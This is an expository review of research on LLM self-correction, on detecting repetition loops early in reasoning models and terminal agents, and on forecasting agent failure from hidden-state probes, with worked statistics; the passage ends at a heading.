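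DeVilling's results are too narrow to establish the conclusion that self-correction without outside information has a structural limit. Only 36 of the unchecked sequences involved arithmetic or code, where an answer can be clearly right or wrong, and larger models might do better. Other experiments have found that revision without outside information can substantially raise accuracy.

Editing also differs from answering a question. When Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 revise abstracts, the model already had the facts and only had to improve their wording. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the original, first revision and tenth revision of 10 of the 50 abstracts, and chose the tenth revision every time. The average conciseness score, on a five-point scale, rose from 3.9 for the originals to 4.2 for the first revisions and 5.0 for the tenth.

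In this case, the settled text seems to have been the best. But most of the editing happened in the first few revisions, so it is surprising that the later, smaller edits improved the conciseness score more than the first revision did. The judge also gave every version a perfect score for technical accuracy, so it would be useful for a human expert to check both results.

### What an outside check adds

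In DeVilling's experiment, one check raised the average change in the outputs by 28%, from 0.148 at iteration 2 to 0.190 at iteration 4, and the outputs kept changing afterward. However, DeVilling does not report whether the checked runs ended with more correct answers. Any new text in the prompt could make the next output differ, so a fair test would also insert an irrelevant passage and compare accuracy.

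*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested how accuracy changed when five models were told whether their first answer to a multiple-choice question was right, but not which answer was correct. The gain over ordinary self-reflection ranged from 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 7.4 points for GPT-4o. This does not prove that the models understood their mistakes, because with four choices, a model that ruled out its wrong answer and guessed among the other three would fix a third of its errors on average.

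Outside information can also have almost no effect. When Tripathy and Krishnan drew the correct box on the image in place of the model's own, the model's next box had an average overlap of 0.64 with the true box, compared with 0.63 without this help.

Further revision can break work that is already correct. In *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026), Llama 3.2 revised 357 Python programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when it saw only the task and the program, but 100 when it also saw material written by another model. That material contained no test results. Running the tests again would have shown which revisions to reject.

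### Two rates determine where accuracy ends up

Self-correction has two opposing effects, because it fixes some wrong answers and breaks some right ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, model this with two states, right and wrong. Let k be the probability that a right answer stays right in one round, and f the probability that a wrong answer becomes right. If A(t) is the accuracy after t rounds, then

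A(t+1) = kA(t) + f(1 − A(t)).

The first term counts the right answers that survive, and the second counts the wrong answers that the model fixes. Accuracy stops changing when these gains and losses balance, at

L = f/(1 − k + f).

Each round multiplies the distance from L by k − f, so

A(t) = L − (k − f)^t (L − A(0)).

This has the same form as the one-number model of a noisy loop, with L as the level and k − f as the multiplier.

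Suppose each round of revision keeps a right answer right with probability 0.95 and corrects a wrong one with probability 0.10. Accuracy then approaches 0.10/(0.05 + 0.10), or 66.7%, and the gap between accuracy and that limit shrinks by 15% per round. Revision therefore helps if accuracy starts below 66.7% and hurts if it starts above.

| Round | Starting at 40% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
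| 0 | 40.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 44.0% | 86.5% |
| 2 | 47.4% | 83.5% |
| 5 | 54.8% | 77.0% |
| 10 | 61.4% | 71.3% |

If a model's accuracy starts above L, it falls to L, so L is not always the upper bound that Yang and colleagues call it. They found such a case when they asked Llama 3 8B "Are you sure?" on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The question led the model to abandon right answers, and its accuracy declined over the rounds.

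Individual answers can keep changing even after overall accuracy has settled. At the 66.7% limit, 5% of the right answers, or 3.3% of all answers, become wrong in each round. The model corrects the same number of wrong answers, so overall accuracy stays the same.

### Why good models have more to lose

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured how one round of revision affected accuracy across 29 open-weight models and three sets of questions. Revision reduced accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and question set. Two cases show that the starting accuracy matters.

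| | Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Wrong answers fixed | 381 of 1,089 (35.0%) | 122 of 349 (35.0%) |
| Right answers broken | 44 of 230 (19.1%) | 159 of 2,921 (5.4%) |
| Accuracy after | 43.0% | 88.2% |
| Limit from the two-state model | 65% | 87% |

Both models fixed 35% of their wrong answers. The larger model broke a much smaller share of its right answers, but it was the only one to lose accuracy, because it had few wrong answers to fix and many right ones to break. Its starting accuracy was above the limit. At a starting accuracy of 95%, a model must fix 19% of its wrong answers to make up for breaking 1% of its right ones.

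The limits in the last row assume that the same rates would apply in later rounds. Zhang ran only one, so they are extrapolations.

### Forecasting from one round

A developer who has many questions with known answers can estimate the two-state model from only one round of revision. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 400 right. After one revision, 380 of those 400 are still right, and 60 of the other 600 have become right. This gives k = 380/400 = 0.95 and f = 60/600 = 0.10, which are enough to calculate the whole curve.

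The developer has to record what happened to each question, because total accuracy doesn't show how many wrong answers a revision corrected or how many right ones it made wrong. Reitich illustrates this with a published test in which GPT-4's score on 200 problems fell from 191 to 183 after revision. The model could have corrected none of the 9 wrong answers and changed 8 right ones to wrong, or corrected all 9 and changed 17, so the correction rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

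Sampling error also makes these estimates uncertain. In the example with 1,000 questions, two standard errors either side of the estimated limit give a range of about 56% to 78%. The forecast for round five is more precise, at roughly 49% to 61%. With only 100 questions, the range for the limit would be too wide to be useful.

Yang and colleagues tested such forecasts against five rounds of actual revision, using some of the 64 possible combinations of eight models and eight datasets. In their plots, the predicted curves follow the measured ones closely, and the two rates stay nearly constant over the rounds for Llama 3 8B. When they changed that model's starting accuracy to values between 0% and 100%, its accuracy on a given dataset still approached the same final value each time. They do not report an average forecasting error, so it is hard to say how accurate the method is or how it compares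 with a simpler one.

### When one round is misleading

Five rounds may be too few to reveal an error in the predicted limit. Suppose half of the questions are easy, and each round fixes 20% of the wrong answers to them. The other half are impossible, and their wrong answers are never fixed. Both halves start at 40% accuracy, and in both, 95% of right answers stay right each round. The first round fixes 10% of wrong answers overall, so the two-state model's forecast is the same as before.

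| Round | Forecast from the average rates | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 44% |
| 5 | 55% | 51% |
| Limit | 67% | 40% |

The forecast is only four points too high after five rounds, but the predicted limit is far too high. As the model fixes the easy questions, a growing share of the remaining errors are ones it cannot fix. The average fixing rate falls from 10% to about 6% after five rounds, so a developer who kept measuring it would notice the problem.

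Reitich tested how much the mix of questions matters. Mistral solved arithmetic problems after seeing a worked solution from Llama 3.2, and Reitich used rates estimated on two sets of problems to predict accuracy on a third. The average error was 0.8 percentage points when the mix of difficulty levels stayed the same, and 7.1 points when the third set contained only one level. Using separate rates for each level reduced the second error to 3.8 points. The same problem would arise in self-correction, which this experiment did not test, if a developer estimated the rates on easy questions and applied them to hard ones.

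The first few rounds on a hard problem can also look hopeless. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, applied the two-state model to individual competition problems. Their 8-billion-parameter model repeatedly checked and revised its own solutions without outside help. It solved one problem only after 80 iterations, which used about 10 million tokens.

Small rates can produce this kind of delay. If a model fixes a wrong answer with probability 0.02 per iteration and breaks a right one with probability 0.01, the limit is again 67%. Starting from a wrong answer, it has a 9% chance of being right after five iterations and a 61% chance after 80. Five failures would therefore be weak evidence that continuing isn't worthwhile, although the cost of the other 75 iterations might be reason enough to stop.

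### How much does a stable answer tell us?

A developer who doesn't know the right answer to a question can observe only whether the model's answer changes. This is useful evidence about whether the answer is right if wrong answers change more often than right ones.

Suppose that a first answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, and it stays the same for two rounds. Right answers stay the same with probability 0.95 per round. If wrong answers do so with probability 0.90, the chance that the stable answer is right is

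0.95²/(0.95² + 0.90²) = 53%.

Two rounds without change have therefore raised the chance that the answer is right by only three percentage points. If wrong answers stayed the same only half the time, that chance would be 78%. Before treating stability as a sign that an answer is right, a developer can use questions with known answers to measure how often right and wrong answers stay the same.

*Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) reports that multiple-choice answers stay highly stable across iterations, and that models rarely correct a wrong first choice. Stability is therefore weak evidence that such an answer is right. On open-ended tasks, models fix more errors in the first few iterations, but later revisions increasingly turn right answers into wrong ones. Accuracy generally levels off after one or two iterations on both types of task.

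Agreement between separate runs can be better evidence that an answer is right than stability within one run. Liu and colleagues ran many revision loops on each problem and took the most common final answer. On nine problems where the most common answer from 128 single attempts was wrong, this method solved five. It can work even when most runs end up wrong, because the wrong answers may be split among several. If 40% of runs give the right answer and no wrong answer gets more than 15%, the method picks the right one. But if a shared misconception leads 50% of runs to the same wrong answer, the method picks that answer, even if every run has settled.

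## Can repetition be seen coming before it starts?

A model that writes one long answer is also running a loop, because each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next. Sometimes the model gets stuck repeating a sentence or a string of digits until it reaches its token limit. Detecting the repetition once it is visible can save the remaining tokens. Earlier detection might save the answer too, but only if something detectable changes before the first repeat.

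### How repetition feeds itself

When a model chooses its next token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that determines how much that token influences the choice. Duan and colleagues found that two reasoning models put most of this weight on the first and most recent tokens. Recent tokens are useful context in ordinary writing, but once a sentence has repeated several times, they are all copies of it. The copies then receive more attention, which makes another copy more likely.

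Parts of the network also seem to specialize in copying. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes neurons in the middle layers that respond to repeated patterns and neurons in higher layers that amplify copying.

The strongest sign of a repetition loop appears late. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model's next-token probabilities look fairly normal when a loop begins, and that the model becomes very confident only as the repetitions accumulate.

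They reproduced this with a small network trained on walks through a graph. One in a thousand training walks went back and forth between the same two points forever. These walks hardly affected the network's early steps, but once the network had gone back and forth a few times, its probability of doing so again climbed toward 1. When the network was trained without these walks, the probability stayed roughly constant.

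### Why a loop starts

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if the same long phrase (a 30-gram) appeared at least 20 times. At temperature zero, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it was trained on, looped in 4%. A model that had learned QwQ-32B's behavior perfectly would loop no more than QwQ-32B does, so the researchers attribute much of the looping to errors in learning.

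One such error arises when the useful next step is hard to learn and an unhelpful one, such as restating a known fact, is easy. Suppose that in the training text the next step is the useful one 70% of the time and a restatement 30% of the time. A model trained on this text that can't distinguish the useful step from four others will spread the 70% evenly over the five, giving each 14%. Restating is then the most probable step at 30%, so at zero temperature the model will choose it every time.

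A second error is a small, persistent preference. When five paths through the graph were equally good, the trained network favored the same one on 80% of consecutive visits to the starting point, so at zero temperature it kept returning to paths that had already failed.

The text so far may not show whether a loop will follow. Pipis and colleagues cut off one of OpenThinker3-1.5B's answers just before its final loop, then had that model and QwQ-32B each continue it five times. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped every time and QwQ-32B never did. A detector that used only the text would have made the same prediction for both models and been wrong about one of them, though this test covered only one problem.

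### Circling before the first repeat

Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops, with 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks are long calculations, such as finding a square root to hundreds of digits, and four are puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi. The models repeated either digits or sentences. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, sampling more randomly reduced both kinds of repetition, but reduced sentence repetition much more.

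| Temperature | Answers that repeat digits | Answers that repeat sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30.6% | 61.4% |
| 0.6 | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| 1.0 | 14.9% | 3.9% |

These rates are much higher than in ordinary use. At a temperature of 0.6, the same model looped in about 7% of its answers to two other sets of hard questions. Stronger models looped less on LoopBench. With reasoning turned on, Claude Opus 4.1 repeated digits in 4.4% of its answers and repeated sentences in 0.3% (2 of 700).

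Some of the digit loops may be correct answers. Duan and colleagues count a run of repeated digits as a loop if it is longer than 500 tokens, reasoning that no problem needs more than 500 digits. But one of their sample problems is to compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros and would count as a loop under their rule if the model used one token per digit.

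Duan and colleagues try to predict only repeated sentences, because calculations can legitimately repeat digits. They averaged the model's internal state over each sentence and used the averages to sort similar sentences into 200 groups. In the runs they plotted, the answer began to cycle through the same few groups well before the text repeated word for word. One group included "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem."

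However, they drew these plots for runs that ended in a loop, and a model can also repeat its reasoning without getting stuck. In one of the answers that Pipis and colleagues printed, OpenThinker3-1.5B went over the same contradiction about six times, then made a different mistake and moved on to a new approach. An alarm triggered by such repetition might have stopped the model before it moved on.

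### Adding up weak signs

The alarm that Duan and colleagues propose gives each sentence a score,

x(i) = w·h(i) + b.

Here h(i) is the average internal state for sentence i, from the model's last layer. The weights w and the constant b come from a classifier trained to distinguish looping text from normal text. A score above 0 suggests a loop. One sentence is weak evidence, so the alarm adds up the scores with a method called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

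S(i) = max(0, S(i−1) + x(i) − r).

The reference value r is the average score in runs that do not loop. S rises when scores are above r and falls when they are below it, but never goes below 0. The alarm goes off when S stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

For example, suppose r is −1, the threshold is 4, and S must exceed it three times in a row.

| Sentence | Score x | x − r | S |
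|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −1.4 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 9.1 |

The second sentence has a slightly high score, but the third sentence's score nearly cancels it. The scores stay high from the fourth sentence on, and the alarm goes off at the eighth.

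Duan and colleagues tested the alarm on eight open models at zero temperature. It went off before the first repeat in 64% to 76% of the loops, depending on the model. The average warning was 37 to 51 sentences, or roughly 1,300 to 1,900 tokens. It also went off in 24% to 34% of the runs that never looped. When a single sentence above the threshold was enough to trigger it, the alarm caught 72% to 86% of the loops, but the false-alarm rate rose to 40% to 62%.

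These prediction results are much weaker than the classifier's results at recognizing a loop already under way, which is a much easier task. On two of the models, the classifier could tell looping sentences from normal ones more than 99% of the time.

The false-alarm rates are also surprisingly high, given that the threshold was 1.2 to 1.5 times the highest S in a separate set of normal runs. With 50 such runs, only about 1 in 51 further runs of the same kind should exceed even the highest S, let alone the threshold.

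A possible explanation is that the normal runs in the test were longer. Because r equals the average normal score, nothing pulls S back toward 0 in normal text, and random variation makes it grow. If the scores were independent with a standard deviation of 1, S would average about 7 after 100 sentences and 15 after 400. A normal answer could therefore set off the alarm just by being long. Setting r higher, between the normal and looping averages, would pull S back toward 0 in normal text.

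### One alarm in twenty

Half of the runs in each test set were loops, which makes the alarm look more reliable than it would be in practice. For Phi-4-reasoning, the alarm caught 74% of the loops but also went off in 28% of the other runs. If 2% of runs were loops, 10,000 runs would contain 200 loops, and the alarm would catch 148 of them. It would also go off in 2,744 of the other 9,800 runs, so only 148 of its 2,892 alarms, or about one in twenty, would be correct.

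| Runs that loop | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 73% |
| 10% | 23% |
| 2% | 5% |
| 0.3% | 0.8% |

The last row uses the rate at which Claude Opus 4.1 repeated sentences on LoopBench. At that rate, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct, assuming the alarm works as well on Claude as on Phi-4-reasoning. Nobody outside Anthropic could easily test that assumption, because the alarm requires access to the model's internal state.

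At a loop rate of 2%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1.5%, with no loss of detection, for half of the alarms to be right. A less accurate alarm could still be useful if it triggered only a small amount of extra work, such as a second check.

### An independent test

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, tested loop alarms on answers in which loops occurred at their natural rate. Three models each answered 3,630 prompts ten times, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. In the main test set, 3% to 9% of the answers ended in a loop. For prompts from two sources held out of training, 0.2% to 1.1% did.

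The researchers placed the onset at the first token of the first copy, before a reader could know that the text would repeat. Another model marked each onset, and human reviewers checked the marks in the test data. The researchers also set each alarm's threshold in advance, so that the alarm would go off in at most 5% of healthy answers in a separate set. The table shows how often an alarm on a looping answer came before the onset.

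| What the alarm uses | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal state | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Repetition in recent text | 27% | 36% | 20% |
| Low uncertainty about the next token | 11% | 12% | 8% |
| Nothing (random alarms) | 25% | 34% | 17% |

These percentages leave out loops that an alarm missed entirely. The random alarms missed about two-thirds of the loops, while the internal-state alarms missed almost none.

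The alarms based on visible repetition came hardly earlier than random ones, and those based on low uncertainty came later. This fits Pipis and colleagues' observation that a model becomes unusually certain only after it has started to repeat itself. Alarms based on the model's internal state came a median of 172 tokens before repetition began on Apertus and 137 tokens before on Llama, but 108 tokens after it began on Mistral.

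In 1,000 answers from Apertus, about 32 would loop. The internal-state alarm would go off before the loop began in 21 of them and after it began in the other 11. It would also raise about 54 false alarms, so about a quarter of all alarms would be correct early warnings. The warnings did not always transfer to new kinds of prompts. On the two sources left out of training, the share of early alarms fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral.

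De Negri and colleagues also show why AUROC is a poor measure of early warning. They included a rule that goes off only when an answer reaches the token limit. Every loop in the data reached the limit and very few healthy answers did, so the rule had an AUROC of about 0.999 on all three models. But it never gave early warning, because by the time it went off, the loop had already used up the token budget.

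The leads are much shorter than the 1,300 to 1,900 tokens that Duan and colleagues report, but the two tests differ in several ways. Duan and colleagues used reasoning models, which write longer answers, and tuned their alarm separately for each model. Their leads also depend on their rule for deciding when repetition had begun, because a rule that puts the onset later makes every lead longer. Both tests used models released between 2023 and 2025, so we don't know whether models from 2026 give similar warnings.

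### Falling entropy in terminal agents

Agents that work through a computer's command line can also get stuck, repeating commands instead of sentences. Duan (a different Duan), Shieh and colleagues measured how uncertain a model was about each action it took in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*. They call this measure action entropy and calculate it from the probabilities of the action's tokens. It is high when the model could easily have written something else and close to zero when it could not.

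Action entropy began to fall tens to hundreds of turns before the agents started looping. Like critical slowing down, this would be a gradual change before an abrupt one, though action entropy measures a model's certainty rather than its recovery from disturbances.

Duan, Shieh and colleagues turn the decline into an alarm by comparing a sliding window of recent entropies with entropies from runs that did not loop. They use the Mann–Whitney U test, which uses only the values' ranks. Suppose the entropies from normal runs are 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and the three most recent ones are 0.85, 0.7 and 0.6. The recent value is lower in 11 of the 12 possible pairs, while about 6 would be expected if nothing had changed. If all orderings were equally likely, the recent value would be lower in at least 11 pairs in 2 of 35 cases, or about 6%.

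That calculation assumes independent values, but consecutive actions in an agent run are often similar. Testing at every turn also makes a false alarm more likely over the course of a healthy run. The threshold therefore has to be based on the false-alarm rate over whole runs, as it was for De Negri and colleagues, not on the 6% rate for a single test.

Duan, Shieh and colleagues also tried two responses. One raised the sampling temperature, and the other replaced the agent's history with a summary.

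| Model | No response | Higher temperature | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

The figures are the share of runs that looped. Raising the temperature prevented more loops, but summarizing preserved accuracy better for strong models. Most loops remained in every case. The reductions don't prove that the warnings were well timed, since the same responses at random moments might also have prevented some loops.

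Entropy can mean something else in studies of agents. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) uses it to measure how evenly an agent spreads its calls across tools within a recent window, and treats a sudden rise as a sign of "meltdown". The entropy is 0 if every call uses the same tool and 2 bits if the calls are split equally among four tools. The paper's definition of meltdown includes repeating the same tool calls, but this measure could miss the simplest loops because the entropy would fall if an agent kept calling a single tool.

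The two measures can even give conflicting results for the same run. An agent that keeps alternating between reading a file and searching it spreads its calls evenly between two tools, although the model may give each next call a probability close to 1. A developer who sets an alarm on "entropy" needs to specify which kind, and whether the alarm should go off when the value rises or falls.

### Counting cycles after they start

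*TIDE* takes a simpler approach and counts loops that have already happened. Its Loop Ratio counts a return to an earlier state as a loop only if the agent immediately repeats the same actions, so it can't detect a four-action cycle until the agent has taken eight actions.

This test needs no training, threshold or access to the model's internals, but it does need a record of the environment's exact state, which is easy to get in a grid game and hard to get on a live website. It can also count sensible behavior as a loop. For example, an agent that checks every minute whether a long download has finished may see the same state ten times before the eleventh check succeeds.

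The strongest models in *TIDE* rarely looped, so such an alarm would be of little use for them. The Loop Ratios of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were at most 0.2% in all five environments. Some reasoning models looped much more. In two environments, including a simulated online store, gpt-oss-120b had ratios of over 9%. Phi-4-reasoning reached 35.7% in the store but stayed below 6% everywhere else.

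Waiting for proof of a loop does little harm if each repeat uses few resources. An agent that goes through a four-action cycle twice wastes four actions, while a false early alarm could stop a run that was about to succeed. Early warning is more useful when a single repeat uses many resources or does damage, such as sending the same payment twice.

### How early is early?

All the early-warning results above measure how long before the loop's onset the warning comes. In De Negri and colleagues' data, the median loop began at about token 820 for Apertus, 1,140 for Llama and 410 for Mistral, so with a typical lead of 172 tokens on Apertus, the alarm still comes after hundreds of ordinary tokens. For terminal agents, a decline can start hundreds of turns before the loop only in long runs.

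Some evidence suggests that a sign can appear much earlier. De Negri and colleagues also trained an alarm that reads a modified copy of the model. On Apertus, it flagged tokens more than 1,000 positions before the loop began at a higher rate than it flagged tokens at any of the first 2,048 positions of healthy answers. They suggest the alarm had detected that the answer would eventually loop. On Llama, healthy answers reached the same rate if they ran long enough, so the alarm may partly have been measuring length there.

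Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection*, come closer to forecasting from the opening. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solve 200 AIME problems and tried to predict which attempts would still be unfinished after 10,000 tokens. This category is broader than repetition, because an unfinished attempt may be stuck in a loop or still working.

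Predictors that used the model's internal state at nine points between tokens 50 and 300 had AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.62. Those that used visible signs, such as repeated phrases and uncertainty about the next token, had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60. Neither improved steadily as the model wrote more. Even these scores may be slightly too high, because Oladri and colleagues replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus its value.

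The problem's position in the exam, which is known before the model starts writing, would have predicted unfinished attempts better than any predictor based on the first 300 tokens. AIME has 15 problems that generally get harder toward the end. In an earlier run on the same 200 problems, 41 of the 87 unfinished attempts were on the last five positions, compared with 18 of the 113 finished ones. Flagging every problem in those positions would have caught 47% of the unfinished attempts and wrongly flagged 16% of the finished ones, for an AUROC of about 0.66.

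## Can an agent's first rounds tell whether its run will fail?

Failure is broader than not settling, since an agent can settle on a wrong fix or reach its hard cap while still making steady progress. But researchers have tested early forecasts of failure on a larger scale than forecasts of any other outcome. Benchmarks grade each run automatically, so researchers can label the data without choosing a tolerance for "settled". One public collection of coding runs contains more than 80,000 graded attempts.

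### Hidden states after one round

Ruan and colleagues tested early forecasts on three small models in TextCraft, a crafting game in which agents follow recipes, and WebShop, a simulated store. Each model made 800 attempts in each environment, with eight attempts at each of 100 TextCraft tasks and four at each of 200 WebShop tasks.

After each round, the researchers recorded the model's hidden state (the numbers inside the network) at the last token of its action. They then trained a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a fixed weight and converts the total into a probability of failure. They split the data by task and tested each probe only on tasks that were not in its training data.

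*Doomed from the Start* predicted failure more accurately after one round in TextCraft, a crafting game, than in WebShop, a simulated store. In TextCraft, the AUROC after one round was 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. In WebShop, it was 0.59 for Qwen3-1.7B, rising to 0.90 by round three, and for Llama-3.2-3B it stayed near chance for the first two rounds.

Ruan and colleagues also tried five signs that need no access to the hidden state, including the probabilities of the model's tokens, the length of its output and the number of rounds with error messages. In the first round, these did barely better than chance. They became useful around rounds three and four, when more than a third of the runs had already ended. Adding them to the probe did not improve it.

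An agent's behavior may reveal more than five simple signs can capture. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) calculated 31 counts and rates from web agents' runs, such as how often an agent repeated an action. They also asked the agent several times what it would do next and measured how well the answers agreed. On live websites, these signals did at least as well as the best alternative for all five models tested. Some alternatives used token probabilities, but none was a hidden-state probe, so the result does not contradict Ruan and colleagues.

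Pan and colleagues also predict something different, because they count a run as failing only from its first serious error that the agent never corrects. The rounds before that error count as on track, even though the run later fails. Their monitor can therefore do well by detecting an error that has already happened, which is easier than predicting one.

### Six gates

Ruan and colleagues use their probes to decide whether to stop a run early. After each of the first six rounds, a gate stops the run if the predicted risk is above that gate's threshold.

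As with the two checks in the first section, false stops add up unless the gates stop the same runs. If six gates each stop a different 2% of the successful runs, only 88% of those runs survive. The individual gates' rates don't show how much their false stops overlap, so the researchers measure survival across the whole series.

They give each gate one of six levels of strictness, which makes 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations. They try every combination on validation tasks and choose the one that saves the most tokens while keeping the target share of successful runs, plus a safety margin of two percentage points. The table shows the savings on separate test tasks.

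| Environment | Model | One gate, keeping 90% of successes | Six gates, keeping 90% | Six gates, keeping 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft | Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| WebShop | Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% |

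Six gates beat the best single gate every time because the search can make each gate strict or lenient depending on when the probe becomes reliable. Part of the saving therefore comes from rounds three to six.

### How many successes does a promise need?

A search through 46,656 combinations will find some that look good by luck. The safety margin reduces this problem but does not remove it. For Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, the share of successes kept still fell below the target in up to 4 of 20 random splits of the data.

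For a formal guarantee, Ruan and colleagues fix the gates and test them once on new runs. Suppose the new sample contains n successful runs and the gates stop none of them. If the true survival rate were ρ, this would happen with probability ρⁿ. At 95% confidence, the test rules out any ρ that makes this probability less than 0.05. The highest rate it can guarantee is therefore

0.05^(1/n).

A sample of 40 successes with no false stops is enough to guarantee that the probe will keep at least 92.8% of successes, and a sample of 114 raises this to 97.4%. Guaranteeing 98% takes 149 successes, and guaranteeing 99% takes 299. These numbers don't depend on how good the probe is, but a single false stop in the sample raises the requirement for 99% to about 473. Only successful runs count, so an agent that succeeds a quarter of the time would need about 1,200 runs to produce 299 successes.

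A fairly good probe can be almost useless when few runs succeed. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in only 106 of 477 attempts. The probe's AUROC was 0.76, but the gates saved only about 4% of tokens at the 90% target because there were too few successes to justify stricter thresholds.

### Hard tasks or failing runs?

The hidden state after one round reflects the task description as well as the agent's first action. Splitting the data by task prevents a probe from memorizing particular tasks, but the probe can still learn that long recipes tend to end in failure. It could then score well by giving every attempt at a long recipe the same high risk.

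Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues argue that high AUROCs in this field often arise in this way, as in the example of the two Django tasks, where the AUROC was 0.900 overall but 0.500 within each task. They explain the difference by splitting the pooled AUROC, which covers all pairs of failed and successful runs, into two parts:

pooled = w × within-task + (1 − w) × cross-task.

Here w is the share of pairs that come from the same task and model. In the Django example, 18 of the 100 pairs do, so w is 0.18. The predictor ranks 81 of the other 82 pairs correctly, which gives a cross-task AUROC of 0.988. The overall AUROC is then 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

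With thousands of tasks, w becomes tiny. It was at most 0.07% in the collections of agent runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied. At that value, a monitor that went from chance to perfect ranking within tasks would raise its pooled AUROC by less than 0.001. The pooled AUROC therefore barely reflects whether a monitor can tell a failing run from a successful run of the same task.

The same problem affects the AUROCs that Ruan and colleagues report. If every TextCraft task had four successful and four failed runs, only 1% of the success-failure pairs would come from the same task. If every WebShop task had two of each, the share would be 0.5%. Ruan and colleagues do not report a within-task AUROC, but they could calculate one because they ran every task several times.

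### Weak early signals that improve later

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated both kinds of AUROC for coding agents built on three Llama 3 models. Their predictor used visible behavior, such as errors and repeated actions.

| Turns seen | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Some runs end before the later checks, so each row covers a different set of runs. But among runs that all lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the improvement doesn't come only from shorter runs dropping out. For a stronger agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.51 through 20 turns.

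They also tested monitors that other researchers had released. One of these, *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), reduces the cost of benchmarks by stopping a run once its result seems clear. Shi and colleagues report that it saves 13% to 26% of steps, with 89% to 97% of predictions correct. On the runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, EarlyEval's pooled AUROC was as high as 0.72 before the agent had done anything, but its within-task AUROC was 0.500 and stayed between 0.45 and 0.52 through the first five steps. EarlyEval can still serve its original purpose, because recognizing hard tasks is a legitimate way to estimate an agent's benchmark score.

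Some published forecasts also use information that a live monitor would not have. For example, a test "after 25% of the run" requires knowing how long the run will last. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a monitor called Automata, it had an AUROC of 0.630 at the 25% mark, but 0.566 at a fixed turn that showed a similar amount of the run. The run's final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614.

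### Which hidden states did the critics test?

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained their own linear probes instead of rerunning the ones Ruan and colleagues built. They used two larger models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each of which had attempted 500 coding tasks ten times. After one to ten turns, the probes' within-task AUROC averaged 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

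The probes identified which software project the agent was working on almost perfectly from the same hidden states, so the weak forecasts were not due to a broken probe. For Laguna-XS.2, the test was sensitive enough to rule out a within-task AUROC above about 0.55, though a small effect, such as 0.53, remains possible.

This is good evidence that early hidden states are little help in predicting which attempts at a coding task will fail, at least for these two models and this type of probe. It is weaker evidence about crafting and shopping, particularly because weaker agents seem to fail more predictably. In a comparison of 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest but only 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Ruan and colleagues used models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, so those models' early failures may be unusually easy to recognize.

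### Can both papers be right?

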